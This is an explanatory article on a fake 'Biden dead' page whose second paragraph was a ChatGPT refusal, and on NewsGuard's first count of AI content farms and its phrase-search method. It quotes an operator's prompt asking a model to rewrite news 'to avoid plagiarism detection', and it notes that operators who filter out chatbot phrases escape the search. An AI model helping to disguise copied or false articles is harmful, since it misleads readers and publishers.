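# The false "Biden dead. Harris acting President" article and the first count of AI content farms

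## The article and the website that published it

In April 2023, a website called CelebritiesDeaths.com falsely reported that US President Joe Biden had died, under the headline "Biden dead. Harris acting President, address 9am ET". The article drew attention because of its second paragraph, in which an AI chatbot declined to write the story. It became a stock example of websites that fill their pages with machine-written text to earn advertising money, largely because *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) quoted it in a count of 49 such sites. Sadeghi and Arvanitis wrote the report for NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites and sells its ratings to advertisers and others.

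The article opened with the words "BREAKING: The White House has reported", followed by the claim that Biden had "passed away peacefully in his sleep". The text then turned into a refusal: "I'm sorry, I cannot complete this prompt". It said the request went against the "use case policy on generating misleading content" of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and added that it is "not ethical to fabricate news about the death of someone", especially a president.

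Biden's public appearances later that month show that the story was false. He hosted the South Korean president at a state dinner on 26 April and appeared on the White House lawn the next day, as PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, noted in response to a different rumour. The headline also gets constitutional law wrong, because when a US president dies, the vice president becomes president, not acting president.

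The article was published in April 2023, but the exact day is uncertain. Rappler, a Philippine news site, pointed its readers to an archived copy. Sputnik International's *Researchers Warn of Fake News Apocalypse Ahead, Fueled by AI* (2023) also mentions a cached text and dates the article to 2 April, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and no other account gives that day. The Verge's *AI is being used to generate whole spam sites* dates it only to "early April". In *Dozens of News Sites are Using AI Chatbots to Churn Out Questionable Content*, the Futurism journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré writes that the site claimed Biden "had died on April 1, 2023", which might be the date of the supposed death or the date of the claim. If it was the date of the supposed death, publication on 2 April would fit all four accounts.

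### CelebritiesDeaths.com

Sadeghi and Arvanitis write that the site posted "generic obituaries and news on significant figures who have purportedly died". They class it as a content farm, a website that publishes large numbers of cheap articles to earn advertising money. Content farms existed before chatbots, and the early ones paid people to write. An AI content farm is one whose articles are mostly written by AI and that does not disclose this.

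The business depends on programmatic advertising, in which software sells empty slots on a web page to advertisers when a reader opens it. The advertisers have usually set a price and a kind of audience but have not chosen the site, and the site's owner takes a share of the money. Income therefore depends on the number of visits, and a page that disappoints its reader can earn as much as one that took a reporter a week. The cost of writing limited the trade until chatbots removed most of it. Noah Giansiracusa, a data scientist at Bentley University who has written about fake news, told Bloomberg that the scheme had always paid badly, "but at least it wasn't free".

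According to Bloomberg's report on the NewsGuard findings, which the Bangkok Post carried, a handful of the 49 sites sold "guest posts" to customers who wanted a business mentioned so that it would rank higher in search results.

Deaths suit content farms because people search for a name as soon as they hear that the person has died, and for a while there may be few other pages to find. Fast Company Middle East later described a number of AI-written obituary sites, many of them based in Asia and apparently run only for the advertising. One bereaved relative found an obituary of a doctor that was full of errors and whose only specific detail was that her young patients loved her. The page was cluttered with cheap ads. CelebritiesDeaths.com looks like an early example of this kind of site, though it covered famous people instead of private ones.

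Beyond that, very little about the site is on record. Sadeghi and Arvanitis give a registration date for several other sites in their report, and sometimes a place or the name of a self-described founder, but they give none of these for CelebritiesDeaths.com. NewsGuard wrote to the 29 sites that listed contact details, and two confirmed using AI, but Sadeghi and Arvanitis do not say whether CelebritiesDeaths.com was among the 29. No one reports which ads it carried. Bloomberg found that more than half of the 49 sites ran programmatic ads and that about two dozen used Google's advertising technology, so it is a fair guess that this one did too.

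Sputnik International reported on 1 May that the article had already been removed from the site because it was too obviously wrong, but gave no source for that explanation. It has not been established who owned the site, how many people saw the article before it disappeared, or whether the site still exists.

### How a refusal message reaches a published page

A chatbot is a program that answers typed instructions, called prompts, with text. It uses a language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's developers then train it to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. Its reply when it refuses is called a refusal message.

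Sadeghi and Arvanitis call such texts "error messages", and group them with other stock chatbot phrases like "my cutoff date in September 2021". The term is slightly inaccurate, because a model that declines to invent the death of a president has not malfunctioned, and the error is made when somebody publishes its reply.

Content farms usually take their raw material from someone else. BestBudgetUSA.com, another site in the NewsGuard report, mainly reworked articles from CNN. The *Bangkok Post* reported that Biz Breaking News did the same with articles from the *Financial Times* and *Fortune*, and put three "key points" at the top of each summary.

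The operator then adds an instruction to this material. Operators have no reason to show these instructions to anyone, but they occasionally publish one by accident. Indicator, a publication about online deception, relayed a case from Australia in which a network of sites printed its prompt inside an article. In the prompt, the operator told the model to act as an experienced sports journalist and "rewrite the following article" at length, in Australian spelling, and differently enough "to avoid plagiarism detection". The source article would have come next. Dozens of pages on BestBudgetUSA.com contain the model's replies instead. These replies state that the model is "not capable of producing 1500 words" and offer a summary, so the prompt must have asked for an article of that length.

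The model then replies with either an article or a refusal, and both arrive as a block of text. A person copying from a chat window has to read the reply to notice a refusal, and a script that sends headlines to a model and drops each reply into a page template won't detect one unless its author included a check. Without that check, the refusal goes where the article belongs, the template adds a headline and perhaps a byline such as "Admin", and the page goes live.

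The Verge concluded that someone had evidently copied and pasted the refusal into the Biden article without any oversight. The article clearly lacked oversight, but it is less clear that a person pasted in the refusal, since a script would have produced the same page.

The same accident happens outside the news business. ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request as it goes against OpenAI's use case policy* (2024) takes its title from product listings on Amazon and eBay, where sellers had generated thousands of titles and descriptions and posted them unchecked. In the same month, Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024) described a video by the writer Parker Molloy that scrolls through many verified X accounts that had posted a refusal citing "OpenAI's use case policy".

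That odd phrase, "use case policy", also appears in the Biden article. Because shopkeepers and bots had used the same phrase, it is very likely that an OpenAI model wrote the article's second paragraph. The site may have used ChatGPT itself or a writing tool built on the same model. OpenAI did not answer NewsGuard's request for comment.

Filippo Menczer, who studies online manipulation at Indiana University, told Verdict that sites displaying chatbot messages such as "As an AI language model" were the work of "careless bad actors", because a simple text search would be enough to catch them. An operator who runs that search can keep publishing machine-written articles without this giveaway.

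### Who wrote the false paragraph

The refusal is the chatbot's. The paragraph before it, the one that actually contains the falsehood, is harder to attribute, and there are three plausible readings:

- The paragraph was part of the input. Someone, or some script, gave the model a piece of text announcing Biden's death, and the page ended up with both that text and the model's reply.
- The model wrote the paragraph and then refused to go on.
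- A person at the site made up the opening and asked the chatbot for the rest.

In any of these cases, the idea that Biden was dead almost certainly came from outside the model. The refusal mentions fabricating news of the death of "someone as prominent as a President", so the prompt must already have contained a dead president or asked for one. The dispute is over who put the idea into the words that readers saw.

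The wording suggests that the false text was pasted into the model. "I'm sorry, I cannot complete this prompt" is how a reply begins, and nothing in the quoted refusal retracts or acknowledges the paragraph that, on the second reading, the model had just written. The false text also sounds like social media. People open posts about sudden news with "BREAKING:", and the headline is a series of short fragments ending in a time to tune in, which would be unusual for an obituary.

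This reading requires CelebritiesDeaths.com to have joined a model's reply to text from elsewhere, and another site in the same report appears to have done something similar. CountyLocalNews.com published an article whose title read "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt", followed by a lecture on vaccine conspiracy theories. "Death News" looks like the site's own label, and the refusal presumably appeared in the headline because the site had asked the model to write one. On CelebritiesDeaths.com, the headline and first paragraph were intact and the refusal appeared only below them, as one would expect if those parts had come from somewhere other than the refused reply.

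The text given to the chatbot may have been an April Fool's joke. Harrison Dupré reports that the article listed as its source a joke posted on Twitter by a conservative personality, whom the report does not name. If so, a person or a script gathering news of deaths probably picked up the joke on or just after 1 April, treated it as news, and passed it to a chatbot with a request for an article. The chatbot would have refused, and the site would have published the joke with the refusal underneath. A person would therefore have written most or all of the false paragraph, but as a joke and with no connection to the site.

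Other false reports of Biden's death were circulating at the time, but they are poorer candidates. In early April, *Bury the falsehood, not the president*, by PolitiFact's Samantha Putterman, addressed a claim that Biden had already had a funeral. In February, PolitiFact had addressed a claim that he had been executed. Neither claim has much in common with the story of a quiet death in his sleep and a morning address by Kamala Harris.

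The pasted-input explanation is still an inference from a few quoted fragments and one journalist's remark about the source. It isn't settled, because chatbots sometimes start on a request and then break off. A script may also send several requests for one page, perhaps a short one for the opening and a longer one for the body. In that case, the model could have turned the joke into a news lead the first time and refused the second time. The model would then have written the falsehood, and the refusal would still read like the start of a fresh reply. The text of the tweet would help considerably to settle the question. If it contains the sentence about the White House word for word, the site pasted it. If the tweet is only a bare line about Biden being dead, a person or a program expanded it. The rest of the first paragraph would help too, but Sadeghi and Arvanitis cut their quotation off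 with an ellipsis.

The least plausible explanation is that someone at the site wrote the lead. It does not account for the article citing a tweet, and it assumes an operator who took care over the first paragraph but never looked at the second. People do work like that, so it remains possible.

NewsGuard's statement is compatible with all three readings. Sadeghi and Arvanitis introduce the article by saying that "it appears that some sites prompted the AI tools" to produce false or misleading information, but they do not attribute the paragraph to the chatbot. Bloomberg went further in the version that the Bangkok Post printed, listing the article among several instances in which "the chatbots generated falsehoods for published pieces". If the site pasted in the tweet, that description is wrong for this article, because the chatbot generated only the refusal.

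Even NewsGuard's more careful phrase, about prompting a tool to produce false information, may suggest too much intent. If a script picked up an April Fool's joke, nobody decided to deceive. The CountyLocalNews.com refusal seems to respond to a prompt about "vaccine genocide", which is easier to read as a deliberate request for a falsehood. But a site that feeds other people's posts to a chatbot unread could have sent that prompt by accident too.

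## NewsGuard's report of May 2023 and how it found 49 sites

Steven Brill, a journalist and media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, launched NewsGuard in March 2018. Its staff score news sites from 0 to 100, based partly on whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. According to NewsGuard (2023), the sites it rates account for 95% of engagement with online news in the countries where it works. A new site set up to catch search traffic is unlikely to be among them, so NewsGuard had to look for such sites separately.

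McKenzie Sadeghi and Lorenzo Arvanitis searched for AI content farms in April 2023 and published their report on 1 May. The 49 sites they found were in Chinese, Czech, English, French, Portuguese, Tagalog and Thai, and appeared to be written entirely or mostly by language models. Some published hundreds of articles a day.

Sadeghi and Arvanitis write that most of the 49 sites did not advance misinformation. They say this just before introducing the Biden article, so by their own account that article was an exception. The typical site was dull and unoriginal, though some articles contained facts that a model had made up.

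### The search

Sadeghi and Arvanitis looked for accidents like the one that produced the Biden page by searching for chatbots' stock phrases. They used Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring platform, a service that collects news and social media posts for its subscribers. Bloomberg's story in the Bangkok Post names two such tools, Meltwater and CrowdTangle. CrowdTangle, which Facebook owned, tracked what people shared on social media.

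Finding one of these phrases proves little by itself, because a magazine article about ChatGPT may quote it. The analysts therefore searched other articles on each site for more stock phrases. They also pasted articles into GPTZero, software that estimates whether AI wrote a passage.

Each of the 49 sites had published at least one article with a leftover chatbot phrase. GPTZero could confirm or weaken a suspicion about a site that the phrase search had already found, but it was not used to find new ones.

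Sadeghi and Arvanitis do not give the number of articles they tested on each site, or the share that had to look machine-written before a site counted as "mostly" AI, and anyone repeating the work would need both. NewsGuard published a written definition only on 19 May, after the first count, and has since changed its criteria. The text of the report also names only fifteen of the 49 sites.

It is also unclear how the analysts found the sites in other languages, because every search phrase they quote is in English. They may also have searched for translations, or chatbots may sometimes have refused in English and the sites printed those refusals. A later NewsGuard report, *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023), quotes a headline from a Brazilian jobs site that begins "Sorry, as an AI language model", though NewsGuard may have translated it.

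### Four of the sites

CountyLocalNews.com, a crime and current events site, was especially easy to catch because it printed a chatbot's refusal as a headline. Search engines show headlines in their results, so an analyst could have spotted this one without opening the page.

The sign of AI use on BestBudgetUSA.com was the recurring apology about 1,500 words, followed by a summary that ended with a link to the CNN story. This is stronger evidence than a single refusal because the message appeared repeatedly and readers could compare each summary with its source. The site was registered anonymously in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the owner may have run it by other means at first. Even if the summaries were accurate, the site is open to objection because it relied on CNN's reporting and did not tell readers how it made its articles.

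HistoryFact.in's About Us page stated that the site "was founded in [date] by [Your Name]" and was signed "[Your Name]". The page linked to a free About Us generator, which inserts a customer's details into ready-made text. The blanks show that nobody had finished or checked the page, but they are not evidence that AI wrote the site's articles, because such a generator does not need a language model. For that, Sadeghi and Arvanitis had to rely on the phrases and GPTZero. The blanks are still useful to an ordinary reader. Harvard Chan School's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, a summary of the findings for people who work in health communication, recommends starting with a site's About Us section.

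WaveFunction.info, registered in Shanghai in March 2023, lacked the mistakes found on the other sites. In April it published a smooth article about the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich economies. Sadeghi and Arvanitis quote a sentence from it that opens with "In conclusion", a phrase that chatbots often use, but students do too. GPTZero rated the article as likely to be entirely AI-written.

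That sentence is odder in content than in style, because it welcomes "prompt fiscal support" against the coronavirus outbreak. This sounds like news from early 2020, although Sadeghi and Arvanitis describe the measures as recent. A reader who followed the news might have noticed the discrepancy. A phrase search would not have found this article, and the site is on the list only because a chatbot phrase appeared on another of its pages.

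### What the owners replied

Twenty of the 49 sites listed no contact details. NewsGuard emailed the other 29 and got these results:

- 17 did not respond.
- Eight had given addresses that did not work.
- Two replied without addressing the questions.
- Two confirmed that they had used AI.

The two confirmations were probably only partial admissions. Sadeghi and Arvanitis quote two correspondents from this round of emails, who each admitted some use of AI but denied that it was the main source of the site's articles. These correspondents seem likely to represent the two sites that confirmed, though Sadeghi and Arvanitis do not say so.

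Maria Spanadoris claimed to own Famadillo.com, a site with many product reviews under the byline "admin". She wrote that the site had only tried using AI to edit old articles "that nobody read anymore", and declined a phone call. Adesh Ingale described himself as the founder of GetIntoKnowledge.com, which publishes articles on history and science. He wrote that the site used "automation at some points", checked all its facts, and published its articles by hand under human supervision.

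ScoopEarth.com publishes celebrity biographies in a fixed format (early life, relationship status, net worth) and has a Facebook page with 124,000 followers. After NewsGuard published its report, someone who signed as Niraj from the Scoopearth team wrote that people write all of the site's articles and that it publishes nothing generated by AI. NewsGuard added this denial to the report on 5 May.

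Taken literally, ScoopEarth's denial conflicts with NewsGuard's finding that every site on the list had published at least one chatbot message. But one such message would not show that AI wrote most of the site, and the rest of the case against ScoopEarth would depend on an AI detector's result for very formulaic prose. Sadeghi and Arvanitis do not print the ScoopEarth article that contained the message, so readers cannot settle the matter from their report. The denials from Famadillo and GetIntoKnowledge have the same problem to a lesser degree, since each owner admits to using some AI and disputes only the amount.

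### Bloomberg's review and Google's advertising

Bloomberg's journalists looked at the 49 sites for themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms* (2023) is dated the same day as NewsGuard's report, so NewsGuard had almost certainly given them the list in advance. Their review was therefore a check on the sites NewsGuard had found and could not reveal any it had missed.

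NewsGuard concluded that most of the 49 sites appeared to be content farms and that none disclosed using chatbots. Some of the sites carried Google's ads, which was awkward for the company. Some of the 49 may also have used Google's own chatbot, Bard.

Google spokesman Michael Aciman told Bloomberg that the company judged "the quality of the content rather than how it was created". AI-written text did not in itself break Google's advertising rules, but the company forbade ads beside spam, low-value pages and material copied from other sites. A separate policy barred using automation to manipulate search rankings. Brewster and colleagues quote a further rule against ads on pages with "spammy automatically-generated content", meaning text that a program has produced without adding anything original or useful.

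A site like BestBudgetUSA.com seems to break several of these rules. After Bloomberg asked about the sites, Google removed ads from some individual pages, and from entire sites where it found violations throughout. The rules were adequate for these sites, but Google had not been applying them.

The problem continued after those removals. In May and June, Brewster and colleagues recorded 393 ads for large brands on AI content farms, and Google had served 356 of them. Google then claimed to have removed ads from sites including Medical Outline, a publisher of AI-written health advice that NewsGuard had identified later in May. The site was still showing ads when Gizmodo checked.

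### What a phrase search misses

The method can find only operators who publish chatbot error messages by mistake. NewsGuard acknowledged this in June, when Brewster and colleagues wrote that it could typically find new sites only through such messages and that the true total was probably much larger. Filippo Menczer's remark to Verdict about "careless bad actors" applies to the whole list of 49. That count is a minimum, and the real total can't be estimated from it.

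The detector could have made the opposite error by confirming sites that people had written. GPTZero says that its training data is mostly English prose by adults and that it sometimes flags "highly procedural text" as AI-written. This makes it poorly suited to a list that covers seven languages and includes templated celebrity biographies. De La Salle University's *Fact sheet AI detector tools* cites one comparison in which detectors' accuracy ranged from 55% to 97%, and mentions some evidence of bias against non-native English speakers. GPTZero's result alone would be weak evidence against a small site in India or the Philippines, but it is more persuasive here because all of these sites had also published a chatbot's apologies.

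In *Machine-Made Media*, Stanford computer scientists Hanley and Durumeric (2023) searched for NewsGuard's phrases in a much larger body of text, 15.46 million English-language articles that 3,074 news sites had published between January 2022 and 1 May 2023. They found the phrases in 570 articles on 280 domains, or about 1 article in 27,000.

Forbes had the most hits, with 32, followed by the *Daily Mail* with 29, Fair Observer with 19 and The Register, a technology news site, with 13. None of these is a content farm. Hanley and Durumeric treat the hits as a sign of AI-written articles, and the number rose from almost none in early 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. But many of the hits at Forbes and The Register are probably articles about ChatGPT that quote its replies. If so, a list based on phrase hits alone would have put Forbes near the top, and NewsGuard's second step,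 reading the rest of the site, was essential.

Hanley and Durumeric also trained a classifier, on the output of 19 text generators, to sort articles into human-written and machine-written. It labelled 1.07% of articles as machine-written in January 2022 and 1.78% by May 2023. The May 2023 figure is about 1 article in 56, compared with 1 in 27,000 when they counted by the phrases.

These two numbers exaggerate the gap, for two reasons. Eleven of the sixteen months came before the release of ChatGPT, when there were hardly any such phrases to find. The classifier also wrongly flags some human-written articles. Hanley and Durumeric set it so that this happened to about 1% of a sample from 2015, and that error rate could account for nearly everything it flagged in January 2022. Some of those early articles really were automated, since news agencies had used software for routine financial reports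 for years, but the starting level is unreliable.

The increase is more reliable, because a steady error rate adds about the same amount to both figures and cancels out in the difference. The share of articles the classifier labeled machine-written rose by 0.71 percentage points. The collection contained between 30,000 and 50,000 articles a day, so that is a few hundred more machine-written articles a day, compared with about six that contained a chatbot phrase. On this rough estimate, a phrase search missed at least 97 of every 100 new machine-written articles.

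The real proportion may be even higher. Some of the six were probably journalists quoting a chatbot. Many AI content farms also rewrite other people's news, and the classifier misses some of that text. When Hanley and Durumeric had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 news articles, the classifier caught only 64% of the results at the strict setting they used.

A phrase search that misses most AI-written articles can still find most of the sites that publish them. Suppose that one AI-written article in sixty contains a leftover phrase and that these slips occur at random. A site with 300 AI-written articles would have a better than 99% chance of containing at least one leftover phrase, and some of the 49 sites published that many articles in a day or two. A phrase search should therefore be quite good at finding large sites that nobody supervises.

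But the slips are unlikely to be random. An operator whose script checks for stock phrases will leave none behind, however many articles the site publishes. Small sites, and sites whose owners glance at each page before publishing it, would also tend to be missed. To get on the list, a site had to publish such an error and a search engine had to index the page, so the 49 were probably larger and more careless than AI content farms in general at the time.

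Hanley and Durumeric cannot supply the missing total because they took their sites from existing lists of news outlets. They acknowledge that this largely leaves out sites that appeared after ChatGPT. The machine-written share rose most on the least popular sites in their collection. After the release of ChatGPT, it jumped on small sites and misinformation sites but not on large mainstream ones. They agree with Sadeghi and Arvanitis that researchers need to study obscure sites as well as the most visited ones.

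### NewsGuard's commercial interest

NewsGuard sells protection against the kind of site it was counting. A note at the end of *Rise of the Newsbots* explains that advertisers can license the company's ratings to keep their programmatic ads off low-rated sites. Three weeks later, NewsGuard published *How brands can use NewsGuard to protect themselves* (McCoole and Kane, 2023), which presents the growing number of AI-written sites as a reason to buy those ratings. In March 2026, the company launched a data feed devoted to AI content farms (NewsGuard, 2026).

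The ratings are also disputed politically and in court. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accused NewsGuard of helping to censor conservative media, and NewsGuard has sued the agency for retaliation, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. A federal judge refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction in April 2026, and an appeals court heard the case in October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

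Because NewsGuard sells ratings, it benefits if the sites seem numerous and dangerous. There is little sign that this inflated the count of 49, which rests on text publicly visible on the sites at the time and which Bloomberg's journalists checked. The effect is easier to see in how NewsGuard described the sites to customers. McCoole and Kane call them "AI misinformation spreaders" and write that they "often" produce false or unsubstantiated claims, without giving a figure. Sadeghi and Arvanitis had written that most of the sites did not advance misinformation, and in June Brewster and colleagues wrote much the same about the sites where they had found most of the ads. The analysts' version is more credible because it was less useful for selling ratings.

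## How the article became a stock example

Reporters began retelling the story on the day NewsGuard published its report, and one of the first versions left out the refusal message. On 1 May, The Japan Times (2023) carried Bloomberg's account, which listed the Biden headline as the first of three falsehoods from AI-written sites. The second was an obituary with invented details about an architect's life and work. The third was an unverified TNewsNetwork story, drawn from a YouTube video, about thousands of soldiers dying in the Russia-Ukraine war.

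Bloomberg quoted a different refusal, the CountyLocalNews.com headline about "vaccine genocide", which appears in the longer version of its story in the Bangkok Post. Readers of that version learned that a chatbot had announced the president's death and, several paragraphs later, that chatbots sometimes refuse to write things, but nothing suggested that both had happened on the same page.

The Verge included the refusal when it covered the report on 2 May, and judged that the story "might briefly fool a reader" until the second paragraph. Rappler also quoted the refusal in full. Both outlets made clear that false stories were unusual on these sites, and Rappler called CelebritiesDeaths.com "one of the few identified sites that published false information". Bloomberg mentioned only "several instances" and did not indicate how common they were.

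At Futurism, Harrison Dupré didn't quote the refusal but called it "OpenAI's misinformation disclaimer". That could mislead, since publishers normally add disclaimers to warn readers. Harrison Dupré also wrote that NewsGuard had found similar disclaimers on all 49 sites, but the phrases NewsGuard searched for included remarks about a model's cutoff date, which are neither refusals nor warnings.

International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT-like chatbots create fake news websites, spread misinformation*, which relied heavily on Bloomberg, also left out the refusal. It reported that chatbots had "created false information" on multiple occasions and gave the Biden article as the first example. It quoted the line about Biden dying in his sleep, which made it look as if the chatbot had written that line, though it may not have.

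NewsGuard then shortened its own example in a press release on 8 June, which announced a tracking centre for AI-written news sites (NewsGuard, 2023). It had found 150 such sites by then. The release said only that CelebritiesDeaths.com "claimed that President Biden died in office". The sentence before it concerned *China Daily*, a state newspaper that had cited ChatGPT as support for a false story about an American bioweapons laboratory in Kazakhstan and infected camels. A press release has to be short, and NewsGuard had published the refusal in full five weeks earlier. But the Biden article looks like propaganda when it follows the *China Daily* story and the refusal is left out.

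Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues made the opposite cut in *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024), for which they trained a language model to write Italian news. In a footnote on the Biden story, they quote the whole refusal but omit the false paragraph, writing that the story "started with" the refusal. They also credit Gizmodo with identifying the story, though it was probably NewsGuard that found it. Gizmodo's Mack DeGeurin had put the example into a headline, *No, Biden Isn't Dead* (2023).

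OpenAI's terms forbade customers to present the model's output as human-written, and Puccetti and colleagues use the footnote to support their argument that enforcement is "clearly" not stopping everyone. The refusal is awkward evidence for this because it shows a model declining a bad request. It still gives their argument limited support, since the site had access to the model and OpenAI did not stop it from publishing the output as news.

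### How long it stayed in use

The article was used as an example for a fairly short time. NewsGuard's December 2023 review of the year, *The Year AI Supercharged Misinformation* (Brewster, Effron and colleagues, 2023), includes a selection of the most impactful uses of AI to generate falsehoods. The review doesn't mention the Biden article, but it does include a story about the Israeli prime minister's psychiatrist. Three months later, *Proliferating 'news' sites spew AI-generated fake stories* (McCarthy and Chopra, 2024), from the news agency AFP, opened with the same story. Gizmodo also switched examples. Its *Content Farms Are Already Using AI Chatbots to Plagiarize News* used 37 sites that had rewritten other outlets' journalism with chatbots.

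Official reports, testimony and books that use the article are hard to find, and so are retellings from 2025 or 2026, though passing mentions may well exist. Teaching material drew on NewsGuard's report, but not necessarily on this article. The Harvard Chan School summary says the report matters because AI tools could create whole news organisations, and cautions that the findings were preliminary and had not been peer reviewed.

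The article became famous because it contained a chatbot error message. In June 2026, NewsGuard still listed such messages in "numerous articles" as an example of evidence that a site publishes without human oversight.

### Why this article and not another

The Biden article is the only specific falsehood that Sadeghi and Arvanitis describe in the "Mis-Info Bots" section of their report on the 49 sites. TNewsNetwork appears in the report only as a screenshot, and the architect's obituary does not appear in the text. Bloomberg described both and credited NewsGuard with documenting them, but reporters who worked only from the published report had little besides the Biden article to use as an example of a false story.

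The Biden headline was also much easier to use than the alternatives. In May 2023 readers already knew that Biden was alive, so a journalist could quote the headline without proving it false. The story about soldiers in Ukraine would have needed a paragraph on casualty figures, and few readers could have judged the architect's biography.

The examples from the other sites lacked either a falsehood or proof that AI wrote them. The CountyLocalNews.com headline correctly rejected a conspiracy theory, the G7 article on WaveFunction.info could be identified as AI-written only with a detector, and the apologies on BestBudgetUSA.com accompanied summaries that may have been accurate. A journalist could show both the falsehood and the evidence of AI use on CelebritiesDeaths.com with two short quotations, the second of which explained what was wrong with the first.

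### Fraud, or an old trade made cheaper

NewsGuard's founders saw the sites mainly as deception. Gordon Crovitz told Bloomberg that using models known to make up facts to fill imitation news sites was "fraud masquerading as journalism". He wanted OpenAI and Google to train their models not to fabricate news. In the June press release, Steven Brill compared the sites to the "Macedonian content farms from a few years ago", meaning the websites where young Macedonians earned advertising money from invented stories about the 2016 US election. Brill thought the new sites could become more prolific because they cost even less to run.

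The Biden article is a poor fit for Crovitz's remedy because the model did refuse, and the site published the page anyway. If the site had pasted in the false paragraph from elsewhere, better training could not have prevented it. Leaving out the refusal matters partly because it makes the article look like a straightforward case for safer models.

Better evidence came in November 2023, when NewsGuard found that GlobalVillageSpace.com, an AI-written site owned by a Pakistani journalist, was the source of a viral claim that Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist had killed himself and left a note blaming Netanyahu. The psychiatrist did not exist. The site appeared to have used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010, and Iranian state broadcasting was among those that spread the story. The Biden article probably began in a similar way, with a site mistaking an April Fool's joke for news. Unlike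 the Biden article, the psychiatrist story contained no AI refusal message to reveal how it was written, and it spread.

Crovitz also argued, without relying on any particular falsehood, that programmatic advertising leads brands to fund sites they would never choose. NewsGuard and the audience-measurement company Comscore had estimated that $2.6 billion of advertising a year reached misinformation sites this way, and NewsGuard expected AI to let more operators share in that money or to increase the total. The estimate covers misinformation sites in general. Since most of the 49 sites did not advance misinformation, it does not measure what AI content farms earned.

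Noah Giansiracusa, the data scientist whom Bloomberg consulted, thought the scheme might not be new but had become easier, faster and cheaper, and that the people behind it would keep experimenting. He was also worried about respectable newsrooms. As they automated more of their work, he expected "the top and the bottom" to "meet in the middle", with much lower quality overall. The Verge gave CNET as an example from the top. The technology site had used AI to help write articles, and a review found errors in more than half of them.

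The history of the trade supports him. Scientific American describes "article spinners", programs that disguise stolen articles by replacing words with synonyms, which website owners had used for more than a decade. Its example is a garbled obituary of Brandon Hunter, a former basketball player, that probably came from such a program rather than a recent language model. Both the copying and the interest in deaths therefore predate ChatGPT. But a spun obituary usually sounds wrong from the first line, whereas a language model's version of the same text may read well.

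A more thorough objection to the founders' view is that supply never limited the reach of misinformation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this case about generative AI in general in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argue that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before ChatGPT, yet most people saw few of them. The small group who read a lot of misinformation seek it out, and they already had plenty, so producing more changes little unless somebody both wants it and sees it.

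Some evidence also suggests that AI-written sites had small audiences. Hanley and Durumeric found that the sites with the most machine-written articles were all fairly small or unpopular. Among the most popular misinformation sites, such as Breitbart and Zero Hedge, the machine-written share rose by only 0.70 percentage points. FilthyLucre.com, one of the 49 sites in NewsGuard's first count, had Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts with no followers, although another, ScoopEarth.com, had well over 100,000 on Facebook.

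One reply is that a small site can reach readers through a larger one. 404 Media, a technology news site, found AI-generated articles in Google News, where a page from an obscure site could reach people who had never heard of the site and were not looking for misinformation.

The second is the Netanyahu story, which spread from an obscure site to Iranian state television. It somewhat weakens the argument about reach, but it weakens the one about demand less, because Iranian state media had an obvious use for a story that made Netanyahu look unbearable.

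Puccetti and colleagues offer the third. NewsGuard's count rose from 49 to 840 in about a year, so they infer that the sites must be profitable and that many people must be visiting them, if only to waste their time. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a site can cover its costs with very few visitors when articles cost almost nothing to produce, and part of the rise may reflect how hard NewsGuard was looking. Even many visits would not show that the visitors believed anything false.

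The demand argument seems right about most of these sites, and the founders are right that an occasional story spreads beyond them. The Biden article does not seem to have spread that way.

### Whether anyone believed it

There is no evidence that the Biden article deceived anyone. None of the accounts gives visitor numbers or names a person, social media post or other website that passed the story on as true before NewsGuard wrote about it. Sadeghi and Arvanitis discuss the social media followings of other sites in their report, but not of this one. Far more people probably learned of the article from the news coverage than from CelebritiesDeaths.com.

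That reflects a lack of records, and the site has not published its traffic. Someone who saw only the headline, for example in search results, would not have seen the refusal. Harrison Dupré worried instead that people might spot such pages but AI systems like Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard might repeat them. That was reasonable for chatbots that search the web, but there is no report of either one repeating this story.

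False death reports on obscure sites can mislead people. YourLifeChoices' *How AI-generated ‘news’ creates trauma* describes one that followed the death of a woman called Beth Mazur. A site appears to have combined an accurate report of her death with an opinion piece she had written with Brian Vastag, and announced that both had died. Several of their friends believed it. They had little else to check it against, whereas a president's death would have been on every news channel within minutes.

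### The Biden death rumours of 2023 and 2024

Two later rumours that Biden had died are easy to confuse with the article, and both had a much clearer audience. The first began in July 2023. *President Joe Biden lives and leads, video notwithstanding* (Bliss-Carrascosa, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, examined a 26-minute Facebook video which claimed that Biden had died of a heart attack on 1 July and that the media had orders to keep quiet. The narrator cited an episode of a show on the video site Rumble, and the speaker in that episode cited 4chan, an anonymous forum, where the trail ends. Both the video and the April article said that Kamala Harris would take over, as any story about a dead president would, but the other details differ. In the article, Biden died in his sleep and the White House announced it.

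The second rumour was much bigger. Biden tested positive for Covid-19 on 17 July 2024 and went into isolation. Four days later he withdrew from the presidential election in a letter posted on X. According to Full Fact's *False*, the lack of photographs or video with the letter fed speculation about his health. Some people also took the lowered flag at the US Capitol as a sign that he had died, although it was for Sheila Jackson Lee, a member of Congress who had just died. Briceño and Swann (2024) of PolitiFact noted that Biden returned to the White House on 23 July and told reporters he felt "well".

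NewsGuard also studied this rumour. The Dayton Daily News (2024) reported that the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk was among the first to popularise it on X, with a post on 22 July that drew more than 24 million views. Several of the 19 accounts in the study kept raising doubts after Biden had appeared in public, and mentions of a "body double" on X rose by 74% over the previous two days.

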